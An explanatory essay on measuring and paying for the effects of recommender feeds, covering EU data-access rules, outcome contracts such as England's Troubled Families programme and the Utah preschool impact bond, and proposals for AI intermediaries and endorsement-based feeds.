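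Data access comes closer to verification. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests, which took effect on 29 October 2025, mention A/B test results among the data researchers may seek. A team could therefore request the results of experiments a platform has already run and recalculate the effects, instead of relying on a leaked slide or a company post.

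Researchers have an older right to data that is already public, and the Commission has begun to enforce it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to that data.

Neither route lets researchers order a platform to run a new experiment. If a company has never surveyed both groups in a holdout experiment about their feelings towards other parties, researchers have no result to request. Data access can also come too late for a study that depends on the company's own tools. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and UTS quotes Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues as saying that the treatment they tested there "is no longer possible".

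## Paying for outcomes by contract

A funder that can measure a recommender's effect could also use an outcome contract, paying the supplier for results rather than for services delivered. Governments and foundations have used such contracts for family support, preschools and girls' education. The contracts differed most in how they accounted for results that would have occurred anyway.

| | Troubled Families, England | Preschool impact bond, Utah | Educate Girls, India |
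|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 |
| Who paid | Central government | A county and a charity, later the state | A foundation |
| Who received the money | Local councils | Private investors | Another foundation, which had financed the work |
| Paid for | Families "turned around" | Each year that a child flagged as at risk did without special education | Pupils' learning and girls' enrolment |
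| Allowance for what would have happened anyway | One result in six | None | A randomized control group, for learning only |

### Families in England

After riots in England in August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to turn around the lives of 120,000 "troubled families" by 2015. According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), the government paid councils up to £4,000 per family towards an estimated cost of £10,000. Part of the payment was a fee for taking the family on, and the rest was a reward for results. The maximum reward rose from £800 in the first year to £2,400 in the third, or from 8% to 24% of the estimated cost, so most of the cost never depended on results.

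Under England's Troubled Families programme, a council earned the full reward if an adult in the family left out-of-work benefits and stayed in work for 13 or 26 weeks, depending on the benefit. It earned most of the reward if the family met targets for school attendance, antisocial behaviour and youth crime, wherever these had been problems. *The Troubled Families Programme (England)* (Bate and Bellis, 2019), a briefing for members of Parliament, lists the thresholds. A family could meet the truancy criterion if a child had missed at least 15% of school without permission over three terms, and it met the attendance target if the child then missed less than 15% over three terms. A fall from 16% to 14%, or about four days in a school year, was therefore enough to meet the target. A UK government press release described the same target as truant children having been "back in school for a year".

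Councils reported their own results. The department in charge checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, about 5%. Councils then reviewed their other claims and found 214 more invalid ones. By May 2015 they had claimed success with 116,654 families out of a target of 117,910, or 99%, and 132 of the 152 councils had a success rate of 100%. The real success rate may have been lower even by the programme's own criteria, because the department had encouraged councils to take on more families than their target in case some failed.

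The department also commissioned an independent evaluation. Bewley, George and colleagues (2016) analysed national administrative data for one part of it, in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*. In its post *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme*, NIESR, a research institute that worked on the evaluation, reports no consistent evidence of a significant effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare. Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016) quotes the evaluation's explanation that "similar changes were observed for comparable non-participants".

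The programme could have had little or no effect despite its 99% success rate, because councils chose families who had just had a bad year, such as one in which a teenager had committed an offence or a school had excluded a child. Many families recover from a bad year even without a social worker. The department partly allowed for this. It estimated that existing programmes would turn around one family in six anyway, so it paid for only five results in every six. But if five in six would have improved anyway, the government paid for five results for every one that the programme added.

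The second phase, which began in 2015, kept payment by results. Civil Service World's *Troubled Families* reported that the department was keeping this model under review after a claim that it created perverse incentives, and would use spot checks to make sure councils weren't diluting their support. By 2019, according to Bate and Bellis, data with a better comparison group suggested that the programme had reduced the number of children in care and the number of convictions, but the evidence on employment and school attendance was mixed or incomplete. The support may have done some good, but the 99% figure would have been the same if it hadn't.

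### Preschool in Utah

An impact bond is an outcome contract in which private investors pay for a service up front and get their money back only if it achieves the agreed results. In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J. B. Pritzker agreed to put up to $7 million into preschool places around Salt Lake City. Children took a vocabulary test when they started, and the programme flagged those with very low scores as likely to need special education. The investors received about $2,500 for each school year in which a flagged child did not use special education, 95% of the estimated saving.

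The programme flagged 110 of the first 595 children as likely to need special education. Only one of them used it in kindergarten, so the investors collected payments for the other 109. Early-education specialists consulted by The New York Times in 2015 doubted the result. Good preschools had reduced the need for special education by half at most, and this one appeared to have reduced it by 99%. The test used to flag children was also in English, which many of them didn't speak at home, and it was not designed to predict who would need special education.

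The contract did not require a comparison with similar children who had not attended. If 30 of the 110 children would have needed special education without the preschool, it spared 29 of them, and the investors were paid almost four times for each one. If only three would have needed it, the preschool spared two, and the investors were paid more than fifty times for each. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from the number of children who later used special education. School districts ran some of the preschools and also decided which pupils got special education, so they had an opportunity to game the results, though there is no evidence that any did.

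### Schools in Rajasthan

Educate Girls is an Indian charity whose village volunteers give extra lessons in local schools and persuade parents to enrol their daughters. The UBS Optimus Foundation advanced about $270,000 for three years of this work in one district of Rajasthan. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to repay UBS Optimus according to the results, with 80% of the payment depending on learning and 20% on enrolment.

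The research organization IDinsight randomly assigned villages to receive the programme or not, and tested pupils in both groups. The contract counted only how much more pupils progressed in villages with the programme than in those without it, so nobody had to estimate how much children normally learn in a year. After three years the charity had reached 160% of its learning target and 116% of its enrolment target, and the UBS foundation got its money back with a return of 15% a year. The enrolment figure is weaker evidence because it had no control group and may include girls who would have enrolled anyway.

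Educate Girls had reached only about half its learning target after two years, but exceeded it after changing its teaching methods in the third. Supporters of outcome contracts credit the contract, arguing that the poor interim result put pressure on the charity to adapt. They may be right, but the trial did not test this, because it compared villages with and without the programme rather than the same charity under an outcome contract and an ordinary grant.

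The GO Lab, a research centre at the University of Oxford, says in its guide to outcomes-based contracting that most evaluations assess the service delivered rather than the form of contract. There are few rigorous studies, and their conclusions are mixed.

### Easy cases and results that would have happened anyway

The GO Lab distinguishes three ways providers choose whom to help. "Cherry picking" is keeping people out of a service if they seem unlikely to produce a payment. "Creaming" is concentrating on the participants who are easiest to help, and "parking" is neglecting the hardest. A company paid for the well-being of its feed's users could do all three. It could advertise to cheerful people, give its best recommendations to users whose mood improves easily, and ignore the compulsive users it can't satisfy.

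A payer can prevent cherry picking by fixing the list of people before the work begins and counting all of them at the end, including those who have left. It is harder to stop a provider from favoring the easiest clients (creaming) and neglecting the hardest (parking). Paying more for difficult cases helps if the payer can tell which cases are difficult, but the provider usually knows its clients better than the payer does.

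Pricing can partly address the problem of paying for results that would have occurred anyway. The GO Lab's guide to pricing outcomes advises payers to set the highest price at what an outcome is worth to them and the lowest at what it costs to deliver. They should then lower the price according to how many of the outcomes would have happened anyway.

Suppose a public agency pays a job board to serve 1,000 unemployed users, of whom 300 find work. Serving them costs the board $200,000, or $667 per job found. Each additional job is worth $8,000 to the agency.

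| Would have found work anyway | Additional jobs | Total value to the agency | Highest price per job found | Lowest price the board can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | $2,400,000 | $8,000 | $667 |
| 270 | 30 | $240,000 | $800 | $667 |
| 280 | 20 | $160,000 | $533 | $667 |

An agency that ignored how many people would have found work anyway would think $5,000 a job was a bargain. If that number is 270, a fair price is between $667 and $800. If it is 280, the service costs more than it is worth, so no price suits both sides. Whether the contract makes sense depends on a difference of ten people in a thousand, and the randomized trials of job boards needed very large samples to measure effects of that size.

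### An intermediary that buys results for users

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, wants to extend outcome contracts to ordinary consumer markets. Its paper *Market Intermediaries* (2025) argues that companies sell subscriptions and hours because the results people want are costly to measure. A company with millions of customers also has no reason to negotiate individual terms with a customer worth $20 to it. Prices leave out effects on customers' friends and neighbours, and suppliers control the data that would show whether customers were better off.

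The institute proposes a "market intermediary", an AI agent that bargains for many users at once, measures how they fare and pays suppliers based on the results. The institute points out that some industries already pay for results. Airlines pay for aircraft maintenance by the hours their planes can fly, and some health insurers pay providers according to patients' health. The institute thinks such contracts survive only where the benefit is easy to quantify, assessment is cheap and neither side knows much more than the other. It expects AI to create these conditions elsewhere, mainly by interviewing people cheaply about things that are hard to put into numbers.

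This list of conditions leaves out the supplier's control over the result. A maintenance firm largely determines whether an engine runs, but a feed is one of many influences on whether someone is lonely, and a thousand cheap interviews won't isolate its effect. A reader commenting on the institute's post made a similar point about gyms, whose members' health depends on whether they turn up and train properly.

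The proposal has five parts, which the institute illustrates with car repairs. They could also work for a recommendation feed. Suppose 10,000 people want a feed that helps them see their friends more often, and each would pay a few dollars a month for it.

The *assessor* asks members what they want, and later finds out whether they got it. For a feed, it might ask each month whether they had met a friend in person in the past week. The institute warns that the assessor may miss some of the real benefits and that suppliers may game the answers. The feed's owner could offer a discount to members who report plenty of meetings, or encourage members to count a chat at the bus stop as a meeting. It could also persuade members that they had wanted something easier all along, which is the manipulation problem in the models of changing tastes.

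The *bundler* groups people with similar needs, so that a supplier negotiates one contract worth tens of thousands of dollars a month instead of 10,000 tiny ones. It could put friends in the same bundle and pay only when the whole group benefits, so the price would reflect some of the effects on other people.

The *contract builder* sets a minimum payment, which the supplier receives whatever happens, and a maximum payment for complete success. Confident suppliers offer to accept a lower minimum in return for a higher maximum. Suppose running the feed costs $5 per member per month, and the payment rises evenly, reaching the maximum when 20 more members in every 100 are seeing friends than in a comparison group.

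| Additional members per 100 who saw a friend | Wide contract: floor $2, ceiling $10 | Narrow contract: floor $5, ceiling $7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| 10 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 15 | $8.00 | $6.50 |
| 20 or more | $10.00 | $7.00 |

The wide contract pays a supplier more than the narrow one if the gain is above 10, and less if it is below 10. A supplier's choice of contract is therefore better evidence of the gain it expects than its advertising is. The narrow contract is a poor deal for members if the feed is useless, because they still pay $50,000 a month and the floor covers the supplier's whole cost.

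The floor also lets a supplier whose feed has no effect profit from chance, as other payments for estimated effects do. If the assessor interviews 200 people in each group and about half of them have seen a friend, that supplier would receive about $2.80 on average under the wide contract instead of $2.

The *central mechanism* assigns bundles to suppliers based on their bids, the confidence they show and their past performance. It would also be the natural place to create a comparison group, for example by randomly assigning 2,000 similar people to a waiting list, where they keep their old feeds. The institute doesn't include such a group in its five parts. Without one, a contract that started in February would pay the supplier for any improvement caused by the change of season.

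*Working capital* covers costs until results come in. Running the feed for 10,000 members costs $300,000 over six months, of which the $2 floor pays $120,000. Someone has to lend the other $180,000 and bear the loss if the feed fails, as Goldman Sachs would have done in Utah. Large platforms can finance this themselves, but a small company would have to borrow or choose the narrow contract, even if it had the better feed.

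Members pay for the scheme through the intermediary, so it suits subscription feeds. A supplier that also sells advertising would still earn more when members spent longer on their phones, so the outcome payment would have to outweigh that extra income.

The intermediary needs supervision too, since it both judges the results and handles the money. The institute suggests using audited non-profits that publish their methods and compete for users. Audits would help, but competition could make matters worse if users preferred the intermediary that reported the best results.

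### The 200-person trial

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test the idea on 200 people in the summer of 2025. An AI system would learn what was missing from participants' social lives, match them with events and outings, and route payments to the organizers. In its application for $185,000 in funding, the institute proposed trying a prototype first with groups of 12 to 20. In the main test, the system would have $20,000 to allocate, or $100 per participant, and the institute would compare the system's choices with participants' ordinary spending. The institute listed gaming as a risk that the trial would not test, because a pool of 200 participants wouldn't include the bad actors and arbitrageurs of a real market.

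The plan then narrowed, at least at first. In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to try an app that asks what would be meaningful to do with a friend and suggests small activities. The institute intended to add contracts once the app worked well. Its newsletter listed no trial results as of April 2026, and the funding page still had none in June.

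A trial would test the main claim only if suppliers' pay depended on outcomes. The comparison group would need the same money, because people might enjoy spending $100 however they liked just as much as $100 worth of outings chosen by an AI system. A trial that split 200 people into two equal groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The effects found in the feed experiments were all far smaller, though directly helping people go out with friends could plausibly have a larger effect than re-ranking posts.

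### A feed judged by what users later endorse

The research group Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which it calls a rough research note, focuses on the ranking score rather than the contract. It describes a feed that people would still be glad to have seen weeks later. The system would ask users to rate items a few days after viewing them. It would also record what they are naturally drawn to, which items led them to others they found worthwhile, and when they would rather have been doing chores or napping. Occasional longer interviews would capture more considered views. A model would then learn to predict all of this from data that is easier to collect.

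The prediction step resembles the survey models that Meta and YouTube already use. The main differences are the delay before people are asked and the mixture of sources, which Forethought includes to avoid optimizing any single source too hard. The delay should help identify videos that hold people's attention but leave them feeling empty. But Forethought concedes that people may struggle to judge afterwards which items were useful. Someone asked on Thursday about Monday's feed may have forgotten most of it, and may endorse a documentary more readily than a comedy sketch that cheered them up.

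In this design the feed's operator measures the outcomes, and users would probably pay, perhaps through a subscription that also buys access to articles on their behalf. An operator that advertised its endorsement rate would have a reason to ask for ratings when users are likely to rate it highly. Forethought also suggests that users' systems could share automated reviews, so that others learn which items people found nourishing. Creators would then have a reason to fake reviews, as sellers do on shopping sites.

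Forethought expects the biggest obstacle to be commercial, since platforms that live on advertising may block add-ons that re-rank their feeds. It argues that users should, on reflection, prefer the better feed, so new services could win them over, starting with people already unhappy with their social media use. Griffith is less hopeful in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, giving the example of a dating app, which loses a paying customer whenever it finds someone lasting love. An outcome contract could address this by paying the app for each lasting couple, though the payment would need to exceed the years of subscription fees the app gave up.

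Later endorsement is still a preference, and Forethought acknowledges that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users wanted to see attacks on the other side. Some might change their minds after a few days, but a committed partisan could still be happy to have seen the attacks.

### Taxes and subsidies

Outcomes such as less hostility between parties are also hard to fund by contract because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. A user who pays $6 a month for a calmer feed receives only a tiny part of any improvement in national politics. Private pools of users are therefore better suited to outcomes that mostly benefit their members, such as a job or more time with friends. Taxes and subsidies can cover the rest, because nobody can benefit while leaving others to pay.

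*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the case for intermediaries and briefly mentions a tax as an alternative. Governments could tax companies at a higher rate for "human-antagonistic" activity, such as addictive products and manipulative social media, than for activity that serves people's values. An assessor, presumably a public one, would decide which transactions are taxed at each rate.

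Such a tax would depend on how officials classified an activity, and companies would contest the classification. Suppose the ordinary rate is 10%, the higher rate is 20%, and a platform earns $1 billion a year, of which officials class 30% as antagonistic. Getting that part reclassified would save the platform $30 million a year, and hiring lawyers to argue for it would cost less than reform.

A government could instead tie the money to measured effects. It might charge a platform for each additional user who reports threats or harassment, compared with a holdout group on a simpler feed, and pay a subsidy when fewer users do. An outside pollster would do the measuring, which would reduce disputes over the results. The platform could still game the scheme by letting the holdout group's feed deteriorate, so the scheme would need the same audits as any contract based on a holdout.

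The Meaning Alignment Institute prefers intermediaries because it thinks regulation and redistribution concentrate power in the state and leave the market's incentives unchanged. A reader replying on its site disputes the second point. Taxes and subsidies can change incentives by making harmful activities more expensive and beneficial ones cheaper, although somebody has to observe the effects, settle disputes and enforce the rules. An intermediary would also need people to do those jobs, and differs from the state mainly in that its members could leave.

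### Who chooses the outcome

Under each of these schemes, someone has to decide what counts as a better outcome. Users have a strong claim to decide, because their own time and attention are at stake, and judging a system by goals they set themselves involves little paternalism. Their claim is weaker when the effects fall on other people. For example, someone who enjoys posts that insult a minority is not the right person to decide whether the feed is doing harm.

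Public bodies can take account of people who don't use the app, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. But those politicians have an interest in the result, because a government that pays for less hostility may especially value a reduction in hostility towards itself.

Communities that a feed affects, such as a minority group or the residents of a town where rumours spread, know about harms that a national average would hide. If 2% of users suffer badly and the other 98% benefit slightly, the average can still go up. Deciding who speaks for a community is difficult when its members disagree.

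Companies know what they can measure and what their engineers can change, so they are less likely to choose a goal that nobody can act on. But they also have the most to gain from an easy goal. Facebook tried out survey questions and chose one that matched what it already wanted to demote. A company that set its own outcome target could likewise choose one that matched what it already wanted to do, and it would have money at stake.

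The objection to political steering applies no matter who chooses the outcome. A contract that pays for warmer feelings towards the other party gives a company a financial stake in what citizens think of politicians. If one party's leaders encouraged violence, accurate reports of it would make people colder towards that party, so the company would earn more by hiding them. A different funder could also use the same kind of contract to pay for hostility.

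Leaving the feed alone isn't neutral, because rankers already move political opinions, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. But citizens may reasonably object more to influence that someone has paid for than to accidental influence. A funder can avoid part of the problem by paying for changes in conduct, such as fewer threats, instead of changes in feeling. People also disagree about what counts as a threat, but less than they disagree about how much they should like their political opponents.

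Those who favour participatory design think the problem is who chooses a recommender's goals. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that designers still decide what a recommender is for and whether it works, even when they have studied their users carefully. They want recommenders for social good to be designed with the people who have a stake in them. On this view, a recommender that changes people's attitudes is steering them if outsiders chose the goal in private, but much less so if the people concerned helped choose it and can see how it is measured.

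Some evidence suggests that people accept goals chosen this way. Edelman and colleagues describe an exercise in which Americans discussed which values should guide ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal questions, then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. They report that 89% of participants considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value didn't win. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes how Meta and other companies consulted a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents in November 2025. So consulting the public is practical, but participants in these exercises weren't asked to approve a change in their own political feelings, and people who are consulted don't necessarily get the final say.

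Participation doesn't remove the objection for people who are outvoted. A majority could decide that a feed should make everyone warmer towards both parties, and the feed would still try to change the attitudes of those who disagreed. Letting them opt out protects them but complicates the payment. If people who opt out no longer count, the supplier gains by annoying its most hostile users until they leave. If they do count, the supplier loses money whenever someone opts out, so it has a reason to make the option hard to find. Asking for consent before randomly assigning people to the new feed, and counting everyone who agreed, would remove most of this conflict but provide no evidence about the people who refused.
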